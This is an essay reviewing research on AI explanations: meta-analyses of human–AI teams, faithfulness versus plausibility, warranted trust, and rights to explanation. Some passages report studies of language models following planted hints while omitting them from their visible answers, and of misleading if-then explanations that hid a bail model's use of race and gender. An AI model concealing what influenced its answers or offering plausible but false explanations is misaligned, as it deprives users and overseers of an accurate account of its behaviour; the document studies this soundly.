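If explanations help people learn more from a case, they can improve a decision without helping anyone choose between their own answer and the AI's. Suppose a model gives a patient a low risk score and the physician also sees no need for a biopsy. A heat map faintly highlights a patch near the collarbone that slightly raised the score. The physician looks again, recognises an early tumour and orders a biopsy, which neither the physician nor the AI would have chosen alone.

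In the example of a hundred cases, an explanation like the heat map could help the person correct some of the 10 that they and the AI both get wrong. A researcher would see this improvement by scoring decisions, but not by using a measure of reliance that counts only disagreements.

Guo and colleagues use a similar argument against Fok and Weld's thesis that explanations help only by letting people verify an answer. They think the thesis leaves out how an explanation combines with everything else the person can see. For example, a statement that the model is often wrong about a certain group of patients doesn't verify any particular prediction, but it could lead a physician to give more weight to something only the physician has observed. It could therefore be more useful than a detailed explanation that only repeats what the physician knows.

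### Fake reviews and random highlighting

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two experiments: Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews and the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues. The behavioural values are changes in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake reviews** | Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
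| | Similar examples | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| | Random heatmap | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| **Book reviews** | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| **Beer reviews** | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

People judging whether reviews were fake had a lot to gain from explanations, because their decisions without them contained little information about which reviews were fake. The heatmaps and examples provided some of what was missing. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive, people already did well, and most of the explanations had almost nothing to add. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanation that provides the most missing information.

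This account makes sense of the difference between the tasks, but it doesn't explain the effect of the random heatmaps. To make these, a program highlighted words in the review regardless of how much they mattered to the model. Such a heatmap gives no information about why the model made its prediction, yet it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. The genuine heatmap raised it by 10, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

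One possible reason is that any highlighting made the AI seem more credible, so people followed it more often. In this task, that alone would raise accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 87% of reviews and a person does no better than chance. If the person follows the AI in ten more randomly chosen disagreements per hundred reviews, about nine wrong answers become right and one right answer becomes wrong, so accuracy rises by 7 or 8 points. Another possible reason is that the coloured words made people read more carefully. The accuracy figures are consistent with both.

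If any improvement in decisions counts as success, the random heatmap succeeded nearly as well as the real one. That may be acceptable to a website that only wants to remove fake reviews, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to claim that the content of an explanation helped people. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients improve after taking any pill, so they give some patients a placebo. A random heatmap can serve as the placebo here. The real heatmap's benefit falls from 10 points to 3 when measured against the random one, and the experiment no longer gives clear evidence of a benefit.

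### An audit for toxic training data

The framework can also evaluate explanations given to people who inspect models. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on comments that weren't toxic. An auditor saw a prompt and one model's response, and had to say whether that model was toxic. Each correct answer earned a point.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The auditor saw short descriptions of one to five of the most important features. One or two features made no measurable difference to the auditor's accuracy. Three raised it by 2 points, four by 3 and five by 4.

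An ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from the fourth and fifth features, because the first three already contained almost all the useful information. The auditor still improved with more features but remained well below the best possible score. Guo and colleagues conclude that it wasn't making full use of the explanations, and suggest that training might help.

However, the auditor was an AI model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions. A human auditor might find five features more confusing than three, or might recognise a pattern that the AI missed. The instructions also differed, because the researchers told Qwen to act as a "model security analyst" only when they gave it features. The experiment shows how to use the framework, but it is weak evidence about what would help a person.

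The proof about ideal reasoners may not apply to this task either. Two models could produce the same text from the same prompt while their internal activity differed. The features might then reveal which model produced the text, even though the prompt and text did not. Finding such differences is one of the main reasons for looking inside a model.

### What the meta-analyses found

Experiments vary so much that researchers have tried to combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known attempt, is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

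People with an AI's help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

What mattered was who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks and found both patterns:

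| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Bird images** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Their result on explanations comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, makes a more direct comparison. It covers 27 papers on classification tasks and compares people who saw a prediction and an explanation with people who saw only the prediction. Explanations improved performance by a g of 0.09. If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, that is less than one extra correct answer in a hundred.

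Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of heat maps for images, likewise found that the details of the explanation had little influence on the results, while the AI's accuracy had a strong influence.

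The newest synthesis covers generative AI. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same, although the second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes:

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024** | 0.64 | −0.23 |
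| **Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026** | 0.53 | −0.35 |

This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The researchers call the finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in many ways from those without. People can improve just by copying a more accurate AI, so the finding doesn't show that explanations helped them judge when to follow it.

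A small average could hide conditions under which explanations work well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. They then compared the combination of person and AI with the better of the two:

| | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
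|---|---|---|
| **Explanations and feedback** | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| **Explanations without feedback** | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues argue that people can learn from feedback which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. The hypothesis is reasonable, but only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied only the feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still added no significant benefit beyond a confidence figure.

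Explanations may also have little effect because people hardly read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. In one explanation, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw the explanation missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on.

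Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions and 72.3% of the time afterwards. These figures include a group that saw no explanations. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%), so participants could have done slightly better by accepting every suggestion.

### Calls for useful interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have begun a similar argument. Many have pursued understanding for its own sake, hoping that uses would follow. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind called for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers work on specific problems and measure their progress on meaningful tasks.

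Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a related standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. How actionable it is depends on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. A tested method for correcting a false fact stored in a model does well on both criteria, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" does badly.

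Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones. For example, adjusting a model's internal features to make it refuse dangerous requests should work better than rewriting the prompt or giving the model some further training. In one benchmark they cite, these simpler methods often did better. For explanations shown to users, they recommend measuring whether people's decisions, speed or reliance improve, and they cite Spillner and colleagues as evidence that improvement isn't guaranteed.

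David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research against the demand for practical results, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and say they don't expect every project to produce an action straight away.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman agrees with the aim but thinks both proposals leave the idea of a concrete task too vague. "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe many tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic models are and how the researcher scores mistakes. If an explanation then fails to help, nobody can tell whether the explanation was poor, the task was too easy or the auditors were trying to achieve something else.

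This is a good criticism of experiments in which a person chooses between a few options. Decision theory also lets researchers estimate how much improvement was possible, which a comparison with simpler methods does not. Decision theory is less helpful when the task is open-ended. Guo and colleagues show how to describe debugging as a decision problem, in which the action is the repaired model and the score is its accuracy on new data. But an ideal reasoner who knew every probability would build the best possible model, and that model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much an explanation could help an engineer with a week to fix a fault.

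### Unknown answers and disputed scores

Researchers can score decisions only if they eventually learn the right answers. Hullman's review began with 46 papers and set aside 11, either because they studied things like emotional responses to recommendations, which have no right answer, or because they only set out to describe behaviour. An explanation given to a rejected loan applicant may not help the applicant decide anything, which raises the question of what explanations are for.

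Even when a right answer exists, the decision may prevent anyone from learning it. A physician who doesn't order a biopsy may never find out whether the patient was ill, and a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using blood tests to determine which patients had heart dysfunction, so their results depend on the accuracy of those tests.

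People may also disagree about the scoring rule. Suppose that, with one explanation, physicians order biopsies for 30 of the 100 patients and find disease in 21. With another, they order 70 and find disease in 37. The better explanation depends on how many points a physician earns for leaving a patient alone:

| Points for no biopsy | Cautious explanation: 30 biopsies | Thorough explanation: 70 biopsies |
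|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 21 + 35 = 56 | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| **0.3** | 21 + 21 = 42 | 37 + 9 = 46 |

The ranking changes at 0.4. A patient who dreads surgery and one who dreads cancer could reasonably disagree about whether the right value is above or below that, and no experiment can settle their disagreement.

Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a range of scoring rules. If one source of information is at least as valuable as another under all of them, researchers can rank the two without choosing a rule. But when the ranking changes, as it does here, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Measuring reliance doesn't avoid this problem, because a researcher who reports over-reliance and under-reliance separately still has to decide which matters more.

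### Deference that looks like success

Judging explanations by decision performance can also reward blind obedience. An explanation that persuaded the coin-tosser in the hundred-case example to follow the AI every time would raise the score from 75 to 80, a behavioural value of 5 points. It could do this by sounding confident, without giving any information about the cases or the AI.

A defender of the criterion could reply that the coin-tosser should defer, because the AI is right in most of their disagreements and the coin-tosser can't tell which ones. If a physician in that position deferred on cancer diagnoses, patients would be better off, and it would be strange to call the explanation a failure because it didn't teach the physician anything.

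This reply is partly right, but an instruction to follow the AI could have done everything the explanation did. The hospital could also have let the AI decide and saved the physician's time. If the reason for involving a person is that they may know something the AI doesn't, a better test is whether the person and the AI together score more than 80. The framework helps because it compares people's score with the best score anyone could get from the same information. If that information shows who is right in every disagreement, the best possible score is at least 90, and someone who always follows the AI falls at least 10 points short.

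The gain also depends on the AI staying as good as it was in the experiment. Suppose the hospital buys new scanners that the model handles badly. The person and the AI still disagree on 30 cases, but the AI is now right in only 10 and the person in 20. The coin-tosser still scores 75. Someone who follows the AI every time because of the explanation scores 70, so the explanation now lowers the score by 5 points instead of raising it by 5.

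## Whether a false explanation can succeed

An explanation can lead people to good decisions without being true. Suppose Rosa and Tom manage identical fruit warehouses. Each receives 100 crates a week, and a model flags 20 that it predicts will spoil in storage. The managers can sell a crate the same day at a discount or store it. The model flags every crate from Hill Farm, where the refrigeration is broken, and no others.

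Rosa reads a true explanation, that the model flags crates from Hill Farm, which makes sense to her because she knows about the refrigeration. Tom reads an invented one, that a scan of the fruit's skin shows it ripening fast. There is no scan, but Tom finds the explanation convincing and has no reason to check where each crate came from. Both managers sell the 20 flagged crates and store the other 80. Of the flagged crates, 16 would have spoiled in storage, and 4 of the stored crates spoil, so each manager decides correctly on 16 + 76 = 92 crates.

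A criterion based only on these decisions must give the two explanations the same score. That seems right if the owner cares only about this week's fruit, because Rosa's better understanding hasn't saved any extra crates. But Tom believes something false about the model he is following, and that false belief may matter later.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing or if it resembles their own reasoning. Tom's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from lending, in which an explanation cites an applicant's stable employment, which the model doesn't use.

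Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that technical language may convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, as when it correctly attributes a model's arthritis diagnosis to a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

A true explanation can still mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less money. The bank doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

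Some text classifiers have two parts, one that selects words and one that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the first part could make the decision itself and signal it through word position, by selecting words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. Readers would wrongly assume that the meaning of the words had affected the classification.

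Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible by trying to predict classifiers' outputs using only the positions of the selected words. For one classifier of film reviews, their predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried some information about the output, though this doesn't prove that the classifier used it.

### Trust with the right cause

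*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to describe what is wrong with Tom's position. On this account, people trust a model to do something specific, such as be accurate or avoid discriminating, and the model is trustworthy in that respect if it can do that. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model more or less trustworthy would change how much people trust it.

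Their example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget may produce both a good model and a polished interface, so the two will tend to occur together. But someone who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. This trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never gives that person a bad prediction.

One proposed test is to measure people's trust in a model, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure their trust again. Researchers might damage the model or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of their original trust was warranted.

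Appropriate reliance compares what people do with how good the predictions are, or could be expected to be. Warranted trust also concerns what people would do if the model were different. Suppose someone replaced the warehouse model with one that flagged crates at random. Rosa's explanation would have to change to stay true, and she would stop following the model. Tom's screen could go on describing the same imaginary scan, so he might keep following it.

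The timing of the second measurement matters, because almost anyone will lose trust in a model after seeing it fail often enough. Tom's trust might look unwarranted after a day and partly warranted after a year.

People can have warranted trust in a model without knowing how it works. Jacovi and colleagues compare a doctor who cites respectable studies with one who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Either can earn warranted trust, and so can a model with a good record on relevant tests. Even an unfaithful explanation could help people form warranted trust, if they use it to check the model's answers and a worse model would fail those checks more often. On this account, an explanation fails if it would be equally persuasive however bad the model was, but it doesn't fail just because it is false.

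### A biased model that looked fair

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately produced this kind of trust. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

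The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It was correct about 83% of the time. They also wrote three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that closely imitated the model's outputs. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

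| What students saw | Match with the model's outputs | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's real rules** | 100% | 9.1% |
| **Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features** | 98.9% | 10% |
| **Rules with none of these four features** | 97.3% | 70% |
| **Rules with only the two wanted features** | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading rules could match the model so well because other facts about defendants carry information about their race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value:

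model: predict 1 if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: predict 1 if x₁ ≥ 0

The explanation gets every output right but names the wrong feature. Researchers call agreement with a model's outputs *fidelity*, which is easy to confuse with faithfulness. A simulatability test could also miss the error, since anyone who applied the misleading bail rules would predict the model's outputs almost perfectly. A researcher would have to ask a counterfactual question to expose the rules, such as whether the model would still class a Black defendant as risky if the defendant were white.

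Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the students' trust was unwarranted, at least their trust that the model didn't discriminate. The researchers had barred race and gender from the last set of rules, so those rules would have omitted both whether or not the model used them.

With about ten students per group, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is large. The study measured willingness to deploy a model, not decisions about defendants. The researchers warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning apparently did little to protect them. Asking questions about the model may help more. Only one of six other students trusted the model when they could explore how it treated different groups, such as defendants of different races.

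### Explanations with no content

An explanation may not need to be about the model's reasoning to succeed. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a library photocopier to make a few copies. People agreed 60% of the time when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% when the reason was just "because I have to make copies".

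Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real explanations about calories and nutritional needs, and a third saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

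| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Said they trusted the algorithm** | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Felt they understood how it processed the data** | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Chose the salad** | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny, so the difference in salad choices could be chance. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that people would get the best result by following the recommendation, on the grounds that the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but the promise could still persuade people. All four who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

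Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one experiment in which empty explanations made people agree with an AI more often, and another in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, uninformative text made AI judges more confident but no more accurate.

False explanations can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations didn't raise stated trust in any of three classifiers. People distrusted the worst classifier, which was right only 3%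 of the time, whatever explanation they saw. People probably resist a false explanation more easily when they can judge the predictions for themselves.

Implausible explanations can also make people trust a model too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A faithful explanation of a model that uses unfamiliar cues could therefore make people reject good predictions.

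### What language models leave out

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether those reasons mention it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. One hint, quoted in the companion paper *Lie to Me* (2026), attributed the answer to "unauthorized access to the answer key database".

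These models write out their reasoning before giving a visible answer. In 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Reasoning and visible answer** | 32.4% |
| **Reasoning only** | 55.4% |
| **Visible answer only** | 0.5% |
| **Neither** | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answer would therefore usually see no sign of the hint, though models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its 819 visible answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of the answer only about 20% of the time.

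These figures are rough. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and a model's output can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it. The count also includes answers that matched the hint but that the model would have given without it.

Tests with planted hints may also be a poor guide to how models explain their answers to ordinary questions. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations usually help others predict the models' answers, but they also examined which changes to a case were most likely to make an explanation badly misleading. In predictions of people's incomes, changing someone's education raised this risk by about 40%, while changing their sex or race made almost no difference. This suggests that the explanations were misleading more because the models had trouble describing complicated judgements than because they were concealing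 prejudice. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected models' answers with the ones their explanations mentioned, and still found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

Making explanations more plausible can make them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the input in a way meant to change that decision. Larger models' edits changed it more often. But when the researchers guided the models with rationales, the edits matched human reasoning more closely and changed the decision less often.

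Users often have trouble noticing that an explanation is false, because they normally see only one response. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted deliberately unfaithful explanations less when they could compare several responses, but not when they saw just one.

Showing people a model's full reasoning may not reveal how the model works. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from models' reasoning about school arithmetic and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four sentences had changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

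The test may be harsher than it looks. In one question, removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed what the model wrote next. People who failed to identify that sentence as influential might still have understood the arithmetic.

Reasoning of uncertain faithfulness can even help people judge answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 125 people judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The published figures imply these acceptance rates:

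| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 61% | 53% |
| **Answer and the model's reasoning** | 76% | 55% |
| **Answer and an argument for it** | 75% | 58% |
| **Answer and arguments for and against it** | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that only arguments on both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the two columns is 21 points for both those arguments and the model's reasoning, and 8 points for the answer alone. People who saw the reasoning accepted more answers overall, but they seem to have told right from wrong as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, which is too few to settle the matter.

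### When an unfaithful explanation is enough

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets someone verify the answer. They compare this with how people justify their own conclusions. According to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people often reach an answer by fast intuition and then defend it with slower reasoning. A listener can use that defence to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how the speaker reached it. By contrast, the full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but too long to help anyone check an answer.

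They are right about cases like the maze with its route drawn in. Tom's explanation is different because he can't check it against the fruit. It affects him only by making the model seem credible.

*From Plausible to Actionable* suggests treating language models' reasons as arguments for people to evaluate, such as the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis. It also warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a doctor can check whether a patient has a fever regardless of why the model mentioned it. The warning applies better to what the doctor has to take on trust, including the assumption that the model has mentioned everything important.

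### After Hill Farm repairs its refrigeration

Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. The example of the two managers shows why this matters. Suppose Hill Farm repairs its refrigeration, so that only 1 of its 20 crates would now spoil in storage. The model still flags all 20, and 4 of the other 80 crates still spoil.

Both managers hear about the repair. Rosa realises the model's warnings are out of date and stores everything, which is the right decision for 19 + 76 = 95 crates. Tom has no reason to connect the repair with a scan of the fruit's skin, so he sells all 20 flagged crates, 19 of them needlessly. He makes 1 + 76 = 77 correct decisions.

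| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa, with the true explanation** | 92 | 95 |
| **Tom, with the invented explanation** | 92 | 77 |

Tom may never discover the problem, because nobody finds out whether a crate he sold would have spoiled. Rosa also has an advantage if the refrigeration breaks at a different farm, since she knows the model won't flag that farm's crates.

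If nobody had told Rosa about the repair, her true explanation wouldn't have helped, and she would have done as badly as Tom. Even without a true explanation, either manager could eventually notice the change by storing a few flagged crates each week to see whether they spoil. But the true explanation lets Rosa act on the day of the repair, before she loses anything to the model's mistakes.

People who can check each answer have much less need for a true account of the model. If a maze program deteriorates, it will start drawing routes through walls, and users will reject them. But most of the tasks that Fok and Weld reviewed didn't allow this kind of checking. In those tasks, an unfaithful explanation could leave users in Tom's position.

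Someone who wants to judge explanations only by behaviour can accept all of this and run a longer experiment. If the experiment included the repair, Rosa and Tom would behave differently and the true explanation would score higher, without anyone measuring faithfulness. This would apply Jacovi and colleagues' test to decisions instead of trust. But researchers have to choose which changes to include, and a true explanation may be useful after a change that none of them thought of.

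## Whether every explanation exists to guide reliance

Rosa and Tom read explanations to decide whether to act on a model's warnings. The farmer at Hill Farm has no prediction to follow or reject, but she might want an explanation because both warehouses keep selling her fruit at a discount. If she learns that the model flags every crate from her farm, she'll look for a problem there and may find the broken refrigeration. Repairing it would save 15 of the 20 crates she sends to each warehouse every week. If she reads the invented explanation about fruit ripening fast, she might start picking earlier, which would do little for unrefrigerated fruit. Before the repair, the two explanations were equally good for the managers, but only the true one would have helped the farmer.

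Someone who judges explanations by reliance could reply that researchers don't design explanations of predictions for farmers. The argument behind that reply has three premises:

1. An explanation succeeds exactly when it serves the purpose for which someone gives it.
2. People explain predictions to users in order to improve the users' decisions.
3. A user who already has the prediction can improve a decision only by following the prediction in the right cases.

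If all three premises are true, an explanation succeeds exactly when it leads users to rely on predictions appropriately. The premises are plausible in Rosa's case, where she gets a warning about a crate and can either sell or store it.

### Understanding for its own sake

Premise 1 depends on whose purpose counts. A company might explain a biased model to get it approved, and the rules that hid race and gender in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study would have served that purpose well. But it would be perverse to call those rules a success. The premise is more plausible if it means the purpose of the person receiving the explanation.

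A different objection is that understanding is worth having even if it serves no further purpose. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, consider tasks that AI can perform and check more reliably than people can. One of their examples is the collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. If a computer has checked a proof, explaining why the theorem is true can't improve a mathematician's decision about whether to accept it, but mathematicians still want to know why. Zhu, Lu and Ding add that people need understanding to work out what they want and to take part in collective decisions.

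This example is about understanding a theorem, but an explanation of a prediction is usually about a model. Most people who deal with a credit model probably don't value understanding it for its own sake, but a researcher who studies how neural networks work might, much as a biologist wants to know how bees navigate without planning to use their method.

The philosopher Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that research on explanations lacks a clear goal until someone says what understanding a model requires, and that an explanation doesn't have to be strictly true to provide understanding. In 2022 another philosopher, Will Fleisher, compared methods like LIME, which describe a complicated model with a simpler one, to the idealised models used in science. Physicists can explain why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure by treating the molecules as points with no size, because their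 actual size hardly matters to this question. By the same reasoning, a simplified explanation can help people understand a model if its errors don't matter to what they want to know. Tom's explanation doesn't meet this condition, because it is wrong about why the model flags a crate.

Zhu, Lu and Ding also hold that how much someone needs to understand depends on the person and the purpose, but that what is true doesn't depend on either. They warn that finding an explanation clear, or feeling confident about it, isn't enough to show understanding. They accept that understanding takes time and money, so people may reasonably decline it. A physician with forty patients to see might not want to know more about the model than the job requires.

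This makes premise 2 too narrow, since improving decisions is then only one reason to explain a prediction. It doesn't refute premise 1, because an explanation that someone wants for understanding serves its purpose by helping them understand.

### The rejected applicant

People affected by a decision often want an explanation even though someone else has already decided whether to follow the prediction. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) discusses counterfactual statements, a common kind of explanation for these people. For example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000.

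She might use this to get a loan later or to contest the refusal, but these purposes require different information. The statement gives her a target, but no obvious grounds for complaint. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes the opposite case, where a tool gives someone a high risk score because he is Hispanic and has a sibling with a conviction for union picketing. Those facts would be enough for him to challenge the legality of the score, but he can't change them.

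An explanation can be correct about the model and still send someone in the wrong direction. Buchholz imagines an applicant called Anne who believes a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low. In fact, two digits of her salary were swapped on her application. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a higher income, she may start looking for a better-paid job. She needs to see the salary figure the bank used.

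Zerilli thinks an explanation can contain fairly little and still let people judge whether a decision was justified. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. Residents would learn almost nothing useful from scans of the councillors' brains during the vote. They want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a belief that tall buildings would spoil the local parks. Zerilli thinks this kind of explanation is often sufficient for a neural network's decisions too.

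One might say that an image classifier "believes" snow is a sign of a wolf. This briefly describes the classifier's behavior without implying that it has beliefs, and makes clear that the reason for labeling a husky a wolf was a bad one.

On this account, an explanation needs to be brief and let people predict the model's outputs much better than chance. Prediction matters because it is a way to check that the stated reasons influenced the decision. The explanation doesn't have to be complete or describe the model's calculations faithfully.

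These two conditions are too weak for someone who wants to know whether a model discriminates. The misleading rules in the bail study were readable and matched more than 97% of the model's outputs, so they would probably meet both conditions. Yet they hid what a defendant would need to know. Zerilli accepts that an explanation can mislead by naming a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses, and claims only that the conditions are sufficient in many cases. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff rejects the more basic idea that these methods reveal a model's reasons.

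People may also know the reason for a prediction but be unable to judge it. In another of Zerilli's examples, a model has learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. Someone who knows only that asthma lowered a patient's risk score can't tell whether that was reasonable.

### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't avoid. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers and used it to help decide whom to fire. The model was complicated and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the firings. Vredenburgh compares their position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the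 charge.

The right is based on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to influence an institution's rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and get mistakes corrected. False explanations are useless or harmful for these purposes because they lead people to change the wrong behaviour or make the wrong complaint. A user who can check an AI's answer may manage with an unfaithful explanation, as Fok and Weld argue, but a rejected applicant has no such answer to check.

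Evidence that something went wrong may not be enough either. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on the personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Because most applicants would not have known what to make of the score, Vredenburgh thinks people also need to know why an institution considers a test or feature relevant.

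Vredenburgh argues that people usually need only a general description of the rules, the reasons for them, and what generally leads to the outcome they want, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay, with experts available to help for free. They seldom need to know how the model processed their own case. This is a reply to institutions that might object that detailed explanations are too hard to understand, simple ones are too vague to use, and personal ones are too expensive.

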